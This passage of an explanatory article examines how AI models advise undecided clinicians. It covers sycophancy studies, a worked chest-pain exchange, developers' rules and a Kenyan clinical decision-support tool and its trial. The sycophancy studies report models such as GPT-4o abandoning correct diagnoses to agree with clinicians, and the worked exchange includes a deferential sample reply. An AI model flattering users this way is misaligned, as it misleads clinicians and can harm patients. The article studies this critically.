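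| Model | Gave in when the clinician was right | Gave in when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right after the model gives in, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% |

GPT-4o's agreement was almost no evidence that a clinician was right, because it changed its answer for nearly everyone who disagreed. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer much less often, so its agreement was better evidence, but it also rejected most of the correct arguments. Assuming that either the model or the clinician is right in every disagreement, GPT-5 with reasoning ends up with the right diagnosis more often than GPT-5 without reasoning only when the model's original diagnosis is right in more than about 60% of disagreements.

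Clinicians can get more independent advice by saying they are unsure. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. Without it, GPT-5's list included the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time when the input was misleading, down from 75.5%. Adding the statement removed this loss, and the model still benefited from good input. But the statement did little to help GPT-5 rank the right diagnosis first.

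Naming both options may help as well. In a further test by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right 59.4% of the time after advice that named only the wrong diagnosis and 82.9% after advice that named both the wrong and the right one. That gain depends on one of the two being right. A clinician who names two wrong options might narrow the model's search to the wrong diagnoses.

### Five ways to answer "I can't decide"

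A model can respond to an unsure clinician in several ways, and the best choice depends on why the case is ambiguous.

| Reply | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | The clinician lacks knowledge, and the evidence favours one answer | It can hide a close call and give the clinician nothing to check |
| A ranked list with probabilities | Several diagnoses are possible, or an unlikely one is dangerous | The probabilities may be wrong, or the right diagnosis may be missing |
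| The strongest case for each option | Experts disagree, or the choice depends on the patient's values | It can make a weak option look as good as a strong one |
| A question about a missing fact | The clinician can easily find out something that would settle the matter | The answer may not change the decision, or the model may not use it |
| Advice to test, wait or consult | Only a test, time or a colleague can supply the information | It can delay urgent treatment or avoid a question the model could answer |

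A ranked list of possible diagnoses is useful when even a low probability of disease warrants action. If a model assigns 80% to muscle strain and 5% to a blood clot in the lung, a single recommendation would include only the strain, but 5% may be enough to justify testing for the clot. The list helps only if the probabilities are roughly right, and many models' probabilities are poorly calibrated.

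Adding missing clinical information can make a model more accurate. The blood culture study mentions earlier work in which AI agents looked for infections caused by central lines, tubes placed in large veins. When people added the missing information, sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% and specificity from 35% to 75%. But a model does not always use the information it receives. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept diagnosing an infection through three rounds of new data and never identified the return of the patient's bone marrow disease, although molecular results were available.

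When the choice depends on values, the model should let the patient's wishes affect its recommendation but not its estimate of the risks. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that doctors can repair or monitor. When the question expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases. No framing consistently moved the models closer to the specialists' consensus. A patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate reason to prefer monitoring, but the clinician needs to know if the advice changed because of that fear rather than the scan.

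Hedging does harm when the evidence favours one answer. Suppose a clinician is split evenly between two diagnoses and the model has good grounds to put one of them at 85%. If the model answers only that both are possible, the clinician has to guess and will be wrong half the time, instead of 15% of the time by choosing the likelier diagnosis.

### A worked exchange

This exchange is invented, and its figures are not medical guidance. An emergency doctor writes: "Woman, 34, sharp chest pain when breathing in since yesterday. Pulse 92, oxygen 98%, legs normal. Probably muscular, but I can't decide whether to scan her for a clot on the lung."

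The model might reply, "I agree this is most likely muscular. Her vital signs are reassuring, and a scan would expose her to unnecessary radiation. Ibuprofen and discharge would be appropriate."

That answer may well be correct, but it invites the doctor to defer to it. It starts by endorsing the doctor's guess and gives no probability. It doesn't mention that a clot can cause the same pain, or that the doctor has left out several facts that affect the risk. The doctor can accept or reject the advice but has no way to check it.

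A better reply would be: "I would not scan her or send her home yet. I put the chance of a clot at about 3%, though anything from 1% to 6% would fit what you have told me. I based this on her age, pulse, oxygen level and normal legs. I have not counted your impression that the pain is muscular, because you have not said what it is based on. Does she take a contraceptive containing oestrogen? Has she ever had a clot, coughed up blood, or had surgery or an injury in the past month? If every answer is no, the chance is about 1% and I would not test further for a clot. If any answer is yes, it is about 6% and I would order a D-dimer, the blood test that helps rule out clots. I am assuming that a scan is worthwhile above about 2%. If she looks more ill than you would expect from these numbers, I would trust that over my estimate."

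The doctor answers that the patient does take such a contraceptive, and adds, "I still think it's muscular." The model should raise its estimate to 6% because the contraceptive is new evidence, leave the estimate there despite the repeated opinion, and recommend the blood test. If the test detects 95% of clots and is negative in half of the people without one, a negative result would lower the chance to 0.6% and a positive one would raise it to 11%. These fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold, so the result would determine whether to scan. If the doctor decides against the test, the model can accept that decision without lowering its estimate.

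The second reply takes longer to read, and a doctor in a hurry may stop after the first sentence, so the recommendation comes first.

### What developers' rules say

Two leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to express it more clearly when a mistake could do serious harm. They rank a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. They also say that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. If it has a concern about the user's plan, it should raise it, then respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern.

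Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to be calibrated, to give honest opinions instead of pleasing ones, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the person's final decision.

Neither Claude's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec gives detailed rules for advising clinicians. In one example in the constitution, Claude may be more forthcoming about maximum drug doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor. The Model Spec's guidance on medical advice mainly covers giving people useful information and suggesting a professional where appropriate, which is little help when the user is a clinician.

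The general rules still support the second reply in the worked exchange, since a model can respect a doctor's decision without agreeing with the diagnosis. But the experiments on sycophancy show that written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them.

### How a Kenyan tool decides when to interrupt

The unsure doctor in the example asked for help. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that also checks the work of clinicians who don't ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. An early version of the tool gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made it automatic:

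1. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green shows a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician decides what to do.

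Penda took several attempts to decide when the tool should check a clinician's notes. It first considered checking them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda set the thresholds by writing examples of each colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs produced a red warning, but Penda relaxed the rules for incomplete medical histories because clinicians were getting too many alerts. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not do.

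Physicians who reviewed the records found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The colours therefore gave some indication of whether there was a diagnostic error, but green did not rule one out. For the choice of tests, the colours did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The reviewers' judgements were also unreliable, since two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

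In a study of 39,849 visits that OpenAI funded and co-wrote, clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At first, clinicians with the tool ignored many of its red warnings, and 35–40% of their visits ended with one unresolved, about the same as for clinicians who could not see the warnings. After coaching and feedback from Penda, that share fell to 20%. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports two deaths that might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts.

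### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) later tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

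| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician who had the tool. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in odds, not a fall in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

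The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Co-author Bilal Mateen told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

AI Consult appeared to improve clinicians' decisions. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. There was no detectable difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

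Clinicians also rejected good advice. The panel considered the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified 72% of the time.

We can learn little about ambiguous cases from these studies because neither reports how unsure the clinicians were or gives separate results for patients whose diagnosis was disputed. The tool mainly checks for gaps in the notes and departures from guidelines, so it should help most when a clinician lacks knowledge or has missed a fact. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a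 heart defect.

The alert gave Njeri something to check instead of a diagnosis to accept, which would also be useful to an undecided clinician. But Njeri had not been trying to decide between a cold and a heart defect. When two diagnoses are both reasonable, an error-checking tool should show green for either one, which does not help the clinician choose.
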